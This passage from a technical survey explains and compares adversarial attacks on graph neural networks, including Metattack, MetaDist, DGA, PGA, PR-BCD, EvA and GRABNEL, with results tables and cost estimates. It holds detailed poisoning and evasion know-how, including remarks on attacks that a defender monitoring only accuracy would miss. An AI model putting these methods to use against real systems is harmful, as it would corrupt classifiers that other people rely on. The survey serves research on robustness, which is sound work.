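A model with one weight w shows the difference. A labelled node has the feature 1 and the target output 1. Let a be the adjacency-matrix entry for a possible edge to a node with the feature −1, so that the labelled node's summed input is 1 − a and its output is (1 − a)w. One gradient step of size 0.5 from w = 0 on the loss ½((1 − a)w − 1)² gives w = 0.5(1 − a). An unlabelled node elsewhere in the graph has the input 1, so its output is also 0.5(1 − a). Adding the edge lowers that output from 0.5 to 0, although the edge touches neither the node nor its neighbours. The meta-gradient of that output with respect to a is −0.5, which matches this change, whereas the gradient with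 w frozen is zero.

Nobody computes J_T explicitly for a real graph. A linear surrogate for Cora has about 10,000 weights, so J_T would have about 37 billion entries. Metattack instead stores the weights from every training step and works backwards through them. Each meta-gradient takes time proportional to T · N².

### One flip at a time, and two shortcuts

The meta-gradient describes tiny changes to an entry of A, and following it directly would fill the graph with fractional edges. So Metattack converts it into a score for each pair of nodes,

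$$S(u,v)=\nabla^{\text{meta}}_{uv}\,(1-2a_{uv})$$

which reverses the sign where an edge already exists and the only possible flip is a removal. It flips the permissible pair with the highest score. It then draws new random weights, trains the surrogate again on the changed graph and computes a new meta-gradient, until it has used up the budget. The surrogate is the linear GCN from Nettack with the softmax left in, and each round of training takes 100 steps.

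Zügner and Günnemann also tried two approximations that avoid backpropagating through training. The simpler one, called "first-order", trains the surrogate and then takes the gradient with the final weights held fixed. It drops the second term of the meta-gradient and would miss the edge in the example above.

The other adds up ordinary gradients over the whole training run:

$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}}\approx\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\lambda\,\nabla_A\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A)+(1-\lambda)\,\nabla_A\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}(\theta_t,A)\Big]$$

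Here 𝓛_self is the loss on the guessed labels. Setting λ to 1, 0 or 0.5 gives the versions A-Meta-Train, A-Meta-Self and A-Meta-Both. Each gradient treats θₜ as a constant, but the sum favours edges that made training harder. A-Meta-Train would detect the edge in the example, because it raises the loss on the labelled node.

### What Metattack achieved

Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes in each graph, let each attack add or remove up to 5% of the number of edges, and trained new victim models on the altered graphs. The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified. DICE, a random attack, was applied here to the whole graph and had access to every true label.

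| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| First-order | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Metattack with true labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

Meta-Self did best overall among attacks that an attacker could really carry out. Giving Metattack the true labels helped only on PolBlogs, so errors in the guessed labels seem to matter little. On Citeseer, the GCN trained on the graph Meta-Self had altered did worse than a simple classifier that ignores the edges.

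These effects are much smaller than those of a targeted attack, and they nearly vanish at lower budgets. Changing 1% of the edges with Meta-Self raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 17.0%, while changing 10% raised it to 34.5%. The attacker also needs to see most of the graph. When Zügner and Günnemann ran the attack on a subgraph with 30% of the nodes and copied the edge changes into the full graph, a 10% budget raised the error on Cora-ML only to 21.2% and had almost no effect on the GCN on Citeseer.

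The original experiments used Cora-ML, which has 7,981 edges, but the result also holds on Cora. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ran Meta-Self on Cora's largest connected component, which has 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges, and the GCN's error rose from 16.4% to 24.5%.

On PubMed, Zügner and Günnemann reported only A-Meta-Self, with 30 training steps instead of 100. The GCN's error rose from 13.8% to 16.4%, compared with 15.3% for DICE. Since A-Meta-Self was also the weakest or close to the weakest of the three approximations on the smaller graphs, this result is weak evidence of how full Metattack would perform on PubMed.

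Shortening the surrogate's training to ten steps weakened Meta-Self on two datasets but strengthened it on another. The error rate it caused fell from 34.6% to 29.9% on Citeseer and from 22.5% to 17.4% on PolBlogs, but rose from 24.5% to 29.7% on Cora-ML. An attacker can evidently still find harmful edges with a surrogate trained this briefly, but not reliably.

Most of the damage comes from the weights the model learns on the changed graph. In one test, Zügner and Günnemann changed a quarter of Cora-ML's edges. A model with weights from the clean graph still classified 83% of nodes correctly on the changed graph, down from 85%. A model with weights from the changed graph classified only about half or less correctly, even on the clean graph. A victim that removed the bad edges after training would therefore gain little unless it also retrained.

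It is less clear what makes the chosen edges harmful. About 81% of Meta-Self's flips on Cora-ML added edges, and most of those joined nodes of different classes. DICE follows the same pattern but does far less damage. Metattack tends slightly towards nodes that are far apart and have few neighbours, but Zügner and Günnemann found no property that clearly separates its edges from ordinary ones.

### The cost of 253 training runs

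A 5% budget on Cora's 5,069 edges allows 253 flips, so Metattack trains its surrogate 253 times. At 100 steps each, this takes 25,300 training steps, and the attack also backpropagates through all of them. Liu and colleagues measured 172 seconds for the whole attack, or about 0.7 seconds per flip.

The attack time grows quickly with the size of the graph because both the number of flips and the time per flip increase. PubMed has 44,324 edges, which allows 2,216 flips, and its N² is about 63 times that of Cora's largest connected component. If the time per flip grew in proportion to N², the attack on PubMed would take roughly 26 hours. Zügner and Günnemann also adapted Nettack for global attacks by running it on one random node after another, but it failed to finish within three days on Cora-ML.

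Memory runs out even sooner. Liu and colleagues found that Metattack used 22 of the 24 gigabytes on their graphics card when attacking Cora. A single table covering all pairs of nodes in that graph takes only about 25 megabytes, so the rest presumably went to intermediate results saved for the backward pass.

The A-Meta approximations are useful only to an attacker without enough memory for the exact method. They need less memory, 13.4 gigabytes on Cora, because they don't keep the training history. But they took 692 seconds, four times as long as the exact method, because they compute a gradient for every pair of nodes at every training step. This added more time than ignoring second derivatives saved.

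### Better gradients for the same training

Several later attacks keep Metattack's loop but are designed to choose a better edge flip in each round. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* introduces AtkSE, which addresses three sources of error in the gradient.

One error arises because a gradient is accurate only for a tiny change in an entry, not for a whole flip. AtkSE shortlists the C pairs with the steepest gradients, sets each entry to several values between 0 and 1, and averages the resulting gradients, without retraining. That average approximates the integral of the gradient over the flip, which by the fundamental theorem of calculus is the loss after the flip minus the loss before it. The attack could also get this difference by running the surrogate on each changed graph, but gradients let it handle a batch of candidates in one pass. With 100 candidates,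 five values per entry and batches of 20, AtkSE would need 25 extra passes per flip, which is few compared with 100 training steps.

Another error comes from the surrogate's random starting weights. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* describes two edges of one graph whose gradients averaged about 0.004 and 0.007 over 500 training runs. The two distributions overlapped, so a single run could easily rank the edges in the wrong order. Averaging over k surrogates would fix this but multiply the training time by k. AtkSE instead adds a fraction of the previous round's gradient to the current one. One flip hardly changes the graph, so the old gradient is still informative, and reusing it requires no extra training.

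The third error comes from the surrogate's sensitivity to small differences in its input. A little random noise in the node features hardly changes their meaning but can change an edge's gradient. AtkSE reduces this sensitivity by using slightly altered copies of the graph.

SRLIM changes the surrogate itself. *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) describes it as using isometric mappings, which preserve distances, so that the surrogate's node representations keep the shape of the graph.

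### Better losses: GraD and MetaDist

Another way to improve the flips is to change the loss they are meant to raise. Meta-Self uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which puts the most weight on nodes the model already misclassifies. If q is the probability the model gives to a node's supposed class, the size of that node's gradient is 2(1 − q). A misclassified node with q = 0.05 gets a weight of 1.9, while an undecided node with q = 0.5 gets only 1.0. The attack therefore uses part of its budget on nodes that are already misclassified.

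GraD, an earlier attack, replaces the logarithm of q with q itself. The weight becomes 2q(1 − q), which is 0.095 for the lost node and 0.5 for the undecided one.

Peng and Xu's own attack, MetaDist, also concentrates on undecided nodes but replaces the guessed labels with probabilities. A "teacher" model trained on the clean graph supplies a probability p_c for each class c, and a "student" retrained after every flip supplies q_c. The attack maximises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, averaged over the unlabelled nodes:

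$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{c} q_c\,\log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

This is large when the student gives a high probability to a class that the teacher gives a low one. Its gradient is small for nodes where the two models agree and for nodes where the student is already wrong with high confidence.

What the teacher learned from the clean graph becomes less relevant as the attack proceeds. Fully retraining the teacher would turn it into a copy of the student and leave no difference between them to maximise. MetaDist therefore makes one small update to the teacher per round, using the gradient from the end of the student's training.

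The table shows Peng and Xu's results for a retrained GCN with a 5% budget, as the percentage of nodes classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 72.1 | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| Meta-Self | 75.2 | 68.3 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| AtkSE | 77.2 | 65.2 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| GraD | 69.5 | 60.5 | 74.4 | 79.9 |
| MetaDist | 67.2 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 73.8 |

MetaDist did best on all four graphs, and on Cora it did about twice as much damage as Meta-Self. AtkSE computes gradients more carefully, which helped on three graphs but weakened the attack on Cora.

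Most of MetaDist's gain comes from the loss. With the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which swaps P and Q, the victim's accuracy on Cora was 75.0%, about the same as after Meta-Self. With the reverse divergence but a fixed teacher, it was 68.4%. The changing teacher mattered more on PolBlogs, where keeping the teacher fixed raised accuracy from 68.1% to 72.4%.

Peng and Xu attribute part of the advantage over GraD to larger gradients, which in their plots are more than ten times GraD's. Larger gradients can't explain the advantage by themselves, because multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the order of the flips.

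The shape of the gradient across nodes is a more likely explanation. MetaDist also leaves the victim model more confident in its errors, which may make them harder for a defence to undo. On PolBlogs, the defended model ProGNN was 92.2% accurate after GraD but only 85.6% accurate after MetaDist.

Peng and Xu report no running times for MetaDist, but it should take about as long as Metattack because it still retrains a model after every flip, and the teacher adds only one update and one prediction per round. This estimate is consistent with Liu and colleagues' timings for GraD, which took 176 seconds on Cora, compared with 172 for Metattack. A better loss makes the attack stronger but leaves its running time almost unchanged.

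### Differentiable Graph Attack: all the flips at once

Liu and colleagues' Differentiable Graph Attack (DGA) trains a surrogate once on the clean graph and gives every pair of nodes an adjustable number for how likely an edge between them should be. It then improves all these numbers together by gradient descent instead of looping over flips.

In each step, DGA samples a sparse graph from the current numbers, keeping a few likely neighbours for each node. It trains the surrogate on that graph for a single step, to approximate full retraining, and computes how the attack loss depends on the edges. The edges affect the loss partly through the surrogate's weights. One version of DGA estimates this effect by comparing two nearby sets of weights, while the first-order version ignores it.

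At the end, DGA compares each pair's number with its value in the original graph. It gives the highest probability to the pairs whose numbers moved furthest towards a flip, and draws the whole budget of flips from this distribution. It repeats the draw several times and keeps the most harmful result. The table gives the accuracy of a retrained GCN with a 5% budget, followed by the attack's running time and graphics memory use.

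| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 83.6% | 95.0% |
| Meta-Self | 66.9%, 114 s, 17.6 GB | 75.5%, 172 s, 22.0 GB | 76.4%, 225 s, 18.5 GB |
| DGA, first-order | 66.9%, 14 s, 1.3 GB | 78.1%, 15 s, 1.6 GB | 87.0%, 13 s, 1.1 GB |
| DGA, with weight effect | 67.5%, 17 s, 1.4 GB | 79.5%, 24 s, 1.6 GB | 87.6%, 8 s, 1.1 GB |

First-order DGA was 8 to 17 times as fast as Metattack and used less than a tenth of the memory. It did as much damage as Meta-Self on Citeseer, about two thirds as much on Cora, and less than half as much on PolBlogs. Liu and colleagues describe the two attacks as nearly equivalent, which overstates first-order DGA's effectiveness on PolBlogs.

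With a smaller budget, DGA compares better with Metattack at lowering accuracy but worse on time. At 1% on Cora, DGA reduced the GCN's accuracy to 79.9%, while Meta-Self reduced it to 82.1%. DGA takes equally long for any budget, whereas Metattack takes less time when it makes fewer flips, about 34 seconds at 1% if each flip takes as long as it did at the larger budget. An attacker who wants to attack at several budgets needs to run DGA only once and can draw a new set of flips for each.

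The first-order version of DGA beat the other version in seven of nine comparisons, even though it ignores the effect that Metattack was designed to capture. This seems to conflict with Zügner and Günnemann's finding that a first-order greedy attack barely worked. But the two attacks differ in more than the gradient, since DGA can revise its choices over many steps and the greedy attack can't. No experiment has isolated which difference explains the results.

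DGA also has less control over how the changes look, because it enforces the budget but doesn't check the degree distribution during the search. Liu and colleagues only plotted the degrees afterwards and found them similar. DGA still stores a number for every pair of nodes. Liu and colleagues expect it to extend to large graphs, but the largest graph they tested had 2,485 nodes.

Some of the comparisons depend heavily on the set-up. GraD lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by only 1.3 percentage points in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but by 13.3 points in Peng and Xu's. Liu and colleagues mention that GraD's original evaluation used whole graphs instead of their largest connected components. That may explain some of the gap, but DGA's lead over GraD is not settled.

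### Partial Graph Attack: only the easy nodes

A global attack can also save work by skipping nodes that are hard to change. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Partial Graph Attack (PGA), which trains an ordinary GCN once as its surrogate and uses the GCN's predictions to choose targets. PGA drops nodes with a very small classification margin, because the victim probably misclassifies them already, and nodes with many neighbours or a large margin, because they would take too many edge flips.

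PGA then shortlists new edges much as SGA does, considering nodes in the class that the surrogate ranks second for each target. The main search is greedy, but it can flip several edges after each gradient computation instead of one.

PGA is an evasion attack, but Zhu and colleagues also tested it as a poisoning attack by training new victim models on the same changed graphs. They did not run full Metattack, and the closest attack they tested was "Greedy", which is Meta-Self without the retraining. The table gives a GCN's accuracy with a 5% budget.

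| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 71.5 | 82.9 | 79.2 |
| Greedy, poisoning | 74.8 | 66.0 | 73.6 | 58.3 |
| PGA, poisoning | 65.9 | 60.2 | 62.4 | 30.2 |

Greedy took four hours on PubMed even without retraining. Zhu and colleagues show PGA's times only as points in a plot, where PGA is faster than most competing attacks, especially on the larger graphs. They give no memory figures for it.

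Retraining barely changed PGA's effect. On Cora, the GCN's accuracy was 66.3% with weights trained on the clean graph and 65.9% after retraining on the changed graph. PGA therefore works in almost the opposite way to Metattack. It damages the neighbourhoods of its targets, so removing the added edges should restore most of the victim's accuracy.

Choosing easy targets accounts for only part of the gain. With randomly chosen targets and everything else unchanged, PGA reduced accuracy on Cora to 70.0% as an evasion attack, compared with 75.3% for Greedy and 66.3% for the full method. Replacing the GCN surrogate with a linear one like Metattack's also weakened the attack, leaving the victim's accuracy at 72.5%.

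PGA lowered accuracy on PubMed by 49 percentage points, although it targeted only 692 nodes, or 3.5% of the total. That is hard to explain unless Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a small set of nodes from which PGA also drew its targets. A budget of 2,216 flips would lower accuracy much more on such a set than on the whole graph. Greedy's drop of 21 points also looks high compared with the 2.6 points that A-Meta-Self achieved in the original PubMed experiment. These figures support PGA's lead over Greedy, but they aren't enough to compare PGA with Metattack.

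PGA's main drawback is that it doesn't target well-connected nodes, so an attacker interested in popular accounts or heavily cited papers would gain little from it. Much of its advantage over other attacks also disappears against defended models. Zhu and colleagues trained GNNGuard, a defence that gives less weight to dissimilar neighbours, on the altered Cora graphs, and its accuracy was 75.9% after PGA and 76.3% after Greedy.

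## PR-BCD and EvA: searching directly on the model under attack

All the attacks described so far choose their flips on a surrogate and rely on those flips to transfer to the victim. An attacker who can run the victim doesn't need a surrogate, so the preparation time P in C(T) = P + T · s falls to zero. In an evasion attack, the flips also don't have to transfer to another model. However, the search time s can grow by more than the training time saved.

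### PGD: a flip probability for every pair

Projected gradient descent (PGD) came to graphs from attacks on images. Xu, Chen and colleagues adapted it in 2019. It gives every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping that pair, and collects these numbers in a table P. During the search, the victim runs on a graph with fractional edges. A pair with no edge gets an edge of weight P_uv, and an existing edge keeps the weight 1 − P_uv. Writing this mixed graph as A ⊕ P, each step of the search is

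$$P\leftarrow\Pi_{\Delta}\Big(P+\alpha\,\nabla_{P}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(A\oplus P,X),\,y\big)\Big)$$

The gradient step, with step size α, raises the probability of flips that increase the victim's loss. The projection Π_Δ then replaces the probabilities with the nearest set of values that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most the budget Δ. It subtracts the same amount from every entry and sets negative results to zero. With a budget of one flip and probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, it subtracts 0.25 and leaves 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

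At the end, the attacker draws actual flips from these probabilities. The number of flips meets the budget only on average, so the attacker draws several sets and keeps the most harmful one that is within budget.

PGD needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory grows with the square of the number of nodes. For PubMed, with 19,717 nodes, a table of these gradients takes 1.56 gigabytes, and *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) puts the memory for a whole attack at around 20 gigabytes. At the same ratio of total memory to table size, an attack on OGB-arXiv would need about 1.5 terabytes.

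### PR-BCD: a small block of pairs at a time

Geisler and colleagues' answer is Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD). It runs PGD on a random block of pairs and keeps changing which pairs are in the block. The attacker sets the block size b, which must be larger than the budget, and the attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw b random pairs and set their flip probabilities to zero.
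2. Run the model on the mixed graph, compute the gradient for the b pairs only, and update their probabilities.
3. Project the probabilities to the budget, as in PGD.
4. Replace the pairs whose probability is zero with new random pairs. If more than half of the block is above zero, replace the weakest half instead.
5. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, go back to the best round so far, and refine its probabilities with a shrinking step size.
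6. Draw several sets of flips and return the most harmful, as *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes.

In the small example above, PR-BCD would replace the pair whose probability fell to 0 with a new pair and keep the other two. The extra memory is proportional to b, regardless of how many nodes the graph has. At 20 bytes per pair, storing 500,000 pairs with their probabilities takes about 10 megabytes.

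On a large graph, PR-BCD never examines most node pairs. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* used it on OGB-arXiv with a block of one million pairs and 200 rounds of replacement, which covers at most 200 million of the graph's 14.3 billion pairs, or 1.4%. Geisler and colleagues argue that an effective attack doesn't have to test every edge. This is plausible because a target usually has thousands of possible neighbours from the wrong class, and connecting it to many of them should do similar damage. In their tests, block size hardly mattered on small graphs but mattered more on larger ones, where extra rounds could make up for a small block.

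PR-BCD was about as effective as full PGD on Cora-ML. With a budget of 10% of the edges, PGD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2%, and PR-BCD lowered it to 64.5%. A greedy version, GR-BCD, which permanently flips the node pairs with the largest gradients in each block, lowered it to 62.2%.

It is also fast. On OGB-arXiv, training the GNN for 500 rounds and attacking it for another 500 took under two minutes in total on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. Metattack took longer on Cora, which has about one seventieth as many nodes, though it was solving the harder problem of poisoning. On Products, a graph of 2.4 million items, the GNN's own memory use became the limit, since training a three-layer GCN took about 30 gigabytes. Changing about 2% of the edges in Products pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a network that ignores the edges.

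Geisler and colleagues also changed the loss. They found on PubMed that cross-entropy spends much of the budget on nodes the model already misclassifies, the same fault that GraD and MetaDist correct in Metattack. Their replacement is

$$\mathcal{L}=\tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq y}z_c-z_y\Big)$$

averaged over the attacked nodes, where z_c is the model's score for class c before the softmax. The slope of tanh is 1 where the two scores are equal and only 0.07 where they differ by 2, so the search concentrates on nodes near the point of misclassification.

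Ignoring misclassified nodes doubled the drop in accuracy compared with cross-entropy in a greedy attack, but it barely helped PGD. Geisler and colleagues suspect that once PGD gets a node misclassified, its edges receive no further gradient, the projection shrinks their probabilities, and the node is classified correctly again. The tanh loss avoids this because it keeps pushing a node until it is somewhat past the decision boundary.

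### Running PR-BCD on the victim or on a surrogate

PR-BCD works on any model whose gradients are available, so an attacker without the victim's weights can run it on a surrogate, as Ngo and colleagues did in their benchmark. The edge flips it finds must then also work on the victim. Flips that Geisler and colleagues found on a GCN lowered the accuracy of PPRGo, a GNN built for very large graphs, from 82.6% to 70.0%, a smaller drop than the GCN's.

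Geisler and colleagues measured the benefit of direct access by comparing PR-BCD, run on the victim, with SGA, which always searches on a linear surrogate. The table gives the percentage of targets that each attack made the victim misclassify when the victim was not retrained. The budget is a fraction of the target's degree.

| Graph and budget | GCN: PR-BCD | GCN: SGA | Linear GCN: PR-BCD | Linear GCN: SGA |
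|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, 1/4 | 38 | 36 | 45 | 37 |
| Cora-ML, 1/2 | 65 | 51 | 57 | 43 |
| Citeseer, 1/4 | 42 | 34 | 39 | 35 |
| Citeseer, 1/2 | 66 | 50 | 62 | 55 |
| OGB-arXiv, 1/4 | 92 | 58 | 91 | 83 |
| OGB-arXiv, 1/2 | 100 | 90 | 97 | 94 |

Geisler and colleagues take PR-BCD's large lead over SGA on the GCN as evidence for attacking the victim model directly. The linear GCN helps test this because it has the same form as SGA's surrogate. SGA loses little in transfer to it, so PR-BCD's lead there must come mostly from a better search. On OGB-arXiv with the smaller budget, PR-BCD led by 34 points on the GCN but only 8 on the linear model, so direct access made a large difference. On Cora-ML, its lead was no larger on the GCN than on the linear model at the two budgets in the table, but with a budget equal to the target's full degree, it led by 14 points on the GCN and 2 on the linear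 model.

Direct access helps less if the victim retrains. Retraining cut that 14-point lead on the GCN to 2 points. To search directly for poisoning flips, an attacker would have to differentiate through training, as Metattack does. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* suggests using few training steps to make that feasible on larger graphs.

### EvA: breeding sets of edges

Gradients can misjudge the effect of a single flip, and flips also interact. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) found pairs of flips on Cora-ML that each lowered the loss when made alone but raised it when made together. An attack that adds up separate gradients would reject both flips.

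The EvA attack is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. It uses no gradients. Each candidate is a complete set of edge flips, stored as a list of node pairs, with as many pairs as the budget allows. EvA starts from random lists, typically 1,024 of them, and improves them over 500 generations.

In each generation, EvA applies every list to the graph, runs the victim, and measures its accuracy on the attacked nodes. EvA keeps the lists that lower accuracy the most. To make a new list, it picks two at random and takes the more harmful one as a parent, then finds a second parent in the same way. It cuts both parents at the same random places, usually 30, and joins alternating pieces from the two. With a single cut, the lists (a, b, c, d) and (e, f, g, h) might produce (a, b, g, h). If a and b damage one part of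 the graph while g and h damage another, the new list damages both.

EvA then mutates the new list by replacing each pair with a probability of 1%. Each replacement must include an attacked node that the victim still classifies correctly, because adding more edges to a misclassified node gains nothing at that node. A misclassified node can still be the other end of a new edge.

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* had already used a genetic algorithm as a baseline in 2018, with cross-entropy as the measure of success. Akhondzadeh and colleagues reimplemented such a baseline and tested their changes separately and together. With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, a GCN kept 78.9% accuracy under the baseline and 72.5% when they improved only the mutation step. Replacing only cross-entropy with accuracy reduced the GCN's accuracy to 54.0%, and making both changes reduced it to 53.0%. Most of the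 gain therefore came from using accuracy as the measure of success. PR-BCD can't make the same change, because accuracy moves in jumps and has no useful gradient.

Accuracy can't guide the search when there is only one target. If a node is misclassified only once four particular edges are added, a list with one, two or three of them scores the same as a list with none. For single targets, EvA therefore uses the tanh loss, which requires the victim model's score for each class. For many targets, it needs only the predicted classes and the targets' true labels. An attacker without those labels could presumably use the victim model's predictions on the clean graph instead.

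EvA only needs a number to minimise, so the attacker can choose goals that have no gradient. Akhondzadeh and colleagues, for example, used it to attack robustness certificates, which guarantee that no change of a given size can alter a prediction. EvA reduced the share of nodes with a certificate without changing the model's accuracy, so a defender who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

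### How much stronger EvA is

The main experiments use an inductive setting, in which the model trains on only part of the graph and the test nodes are added later. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prefer this setting because a model trained on the whole clean graph could in principle resist any evasion attack by memorising it. They put a tenth of the nodes in each of the training, validation and test sets, and average results over five random splits.

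The datasets are Cora-ML, Citeseer, PubMed, OGB-arXiv and two networks of products that Amazon customers often buy together. The table gives a GCN's accuracy after PR-BCD, followed by its accuracy after EvA.

| Graph | 1% budget | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 76.4 / 74.8 | 66.5 / 53.0 | 58.5 / 42.0 | 47.2 / 35.4 |
| Citeseer | 87.4 / 86.7 | 81.0 / 72.7 | 74.3 / 58.3 | 67.6 / 44.3 |
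| PubMed | 75.0 / 72.6 | 64.2 / 56.2 | 55.5 / 42.9 | 43.9 / 39.1 |

These budgets are percentages of the edges that touch an attacked node, and accuracy is measured only on the attacked nodes. On Cora-ML, a 5% budget allows about 75 edge flips if the targets are the 281 test papers, compared with 399 for 5% of the whole graph. The percentages therefore can't be compared directly with those for Metattack in the previous section.

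In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 version, Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA beats the best earlier attack by about 11% on average. The individual results suggest that this means percentage points of accuracy. The lead varied widely with the budget. On the GCN, it was between 0.7 and 2.4 points at a 1% budget, which is the easiest to hide, and between 12 and 17 points at 10%.

EvA's lead also depends on the setting. When the GCN trained on all of Cora-ML, the lead at a 5% budget shrank from 13.5 points to 6.2, and at 20% PR-BCD did slightly better. On the Amazon computers network, EvA led by 4.3 points at a 1% budget but by only 1.9 at 10%.

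PGA, the surrogate-based attack that skips difficult nodes, did worse than PR-BCD and EvA in the inductive setting on Cora-ML, leaving the GCN at 70.9% accuracy with a 5% budget. EvA uses a larger share of its flips than PR-BCD does on nodes with many neighbours or a large margin. PGA excludes these nodes in advance, so its weaker result suggests that some of them are worth the extra flips.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tested a version of EvA that cannot raise any node's degree by more than half. On Cora-ML with a 5% budget, it reduced the GCN's accuracy to 60.2%, compared with 71.1% for LRBCD, a version of PR-BCD with the same rule. On PubMed, LRBCD did more damage than EvA at budgets of 10% and above (60.2% against 61.5% at 10%, and 54.1% against 60.5% at 20%), although Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe EvA as consistently better under this rule.

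Against single nodes, PR-BCD was the better attack with one edge flip, and EvA was better with two or more. With up to ten flips on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two. Neither attack is much needed for one flip, since an attacker who can run the victim model can try every possible edge at the target.

### Memory, time and half a million evaluations

EvA is fast because it combines many altered copies of the graph into one large graph of separate pieces and runs the victim on all of them at once. For 1,024 candidates on Cora-ML, the combined graph has 2.9 million nodes, more than Products. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe EvA's memory as linear in the budget, which is true of the lists, but these are tiny compared with the combined graph. Evaluating fewer candidates at a time saves memory but takes longer. They ran the experiments on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics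 card, and evaluated fewer candidates at once on the larger graphs.

EvA used more computation than PR-BCD in the main comparison. PR-BCD ran for 600 rounds, with one forward and one backward pass in each. EvA scored 1,024 candidates in each of 500 generations, which makes 512,000 evaluations of the victim model.

Counting passes overstates the difference, though, because each PR-BCD pass includes the whole block of 500,000 pairs, whereas an EvA candidate on Cora-ML has only about 8,000 edges. Multiplying passes by edges, EvA's forward passes handle about 13 times as many edges as PR-BCD's. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, the ratio falls to between four and five. On PubMed, with the same settings, this ratio would be about 23. These figures are rough and leave out the work per node, but they all err in EvA's favour.

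Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that PR-BCD's results on PubMed hardly changed when they increased its number of rounds and enlarged its block from 500 pairs to four million. EvA kept improving with more generations and especially with a larger population. They found the two attacks comparable for running times under a minute, so an attacker has little reason to prefer EvA on PubMed unless there is time for a longer run. The researchers plot the timings but don't give a total running time for EvA at its full settings.

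On OGB-arXiv, however, EvA alone was slightly weaker than PR-BCD at a 1% budget, leaving the GCN with 66.9% accuracy compared with 66.3%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues then split the targets into 98 groups of about 500 nodes and attacked one group after another, carrying the changes forward. This lowered the accuracy after EvA to 61.1%. Splitting the targets also improved PR-BCD considerably, although EvA stayed ahead. So PR-BCD can use extra computation effectively if the attacker divides the problem instead of enlarging the block. With 45 candidates and 300 generations per group, EvA needed 1.3 million evaluations in total.

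An attacker who has a copy of the victim model needs only computing time for these evaluations, but an outsider has to send each one as a query. At a tenth of a second per query, 512,000 queries take 14 hours, and each one submits a different version of the graph. If the service reads a live network instead of accepting uploaded graphs, the attacker would have to make every trial change in that network to see its effect. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many evaluations can be unrealistic and leave a version with fewer queries to future work. An attacker could also run EvA on a surrogate, which removes the need for queries but makes the attack depend on transfer again.

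### GRABNEL: a statistical model that saves queries

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (Wan, Kenlay and colleagues, 2021) introduced GRABNEL, an earlier attack that uses queries sparingly. It targets models that classify whole graphs, for example by predicting whether a molecule inhibits HIV. The attacker sees only the probabilities that the model returns for each class, and has separate limits on queries and flips.

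GRABNEL fits a small Bayesian linear regression to the results of its queries so far. For each graph it has tried, it labels every node by its neighbourhood and counts how often each label occurs. In a molecule, a carbon atom bonded to three hydrogens gets a different label from one bonded to two hydrogens and an oxygen. Repeating the labelling captures wider neighbourhoods. The regression relates these counts to the attack loss, which is the log-probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct one. For a new graph, the regression predicts the loss and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

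The attack uses these two numbers to choose the next graph to try, favouring graphs that look harmful or whose effect is uncertain. It searches for this graph with a genetic algorithm similar to EvA's, but runs the thousands of evaluations on the regression and sends only the best graph to the victim. It then uses the victim's output to improve the regression. GRABNEL adds one flip at a time, dividing its queries among the flips, and can reverse an earlier flip. For instance, with 100 queries and a budget of five flips, it would use up to 20 queries on each flip and stop as soon as the victim's prediction was wrong.

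Wan and colleagues call GRABNEL's regression a surrogate, but it differs from the surrogates in Nettack and Metattack, which are trained on labelled data to classify nodes in place of the victim model. GRABNEL's regression only predicts how much a few changes to one particular graph will worsen the victim's prediction, which is an easier task and needs no training labels. Reinforcement-learning attacks on graph classifiers, by contrast, must first be trained on a separate set of graphs.

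GRABNEL fits a new regression for every graph it attacks, so the fitting counts toward the cost per target, s, and attacking more targets doesn't reduce it. Wan and colleagues chose a linear regression partly to limit this fitting time, which grows linearly with the number of queries, whereas that of a more flexible Gaussian process would grow with the cube. Still, choosing each query takes a full search over the regression. That search is worthwhile when the victim's operator charges for queries or monitors for suspicious traffic, but for an attacker with a copy of a small victim, running the model may take less time than choosing which graph to run it on.

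## Structack and L1D-RND: choosing edges without any model

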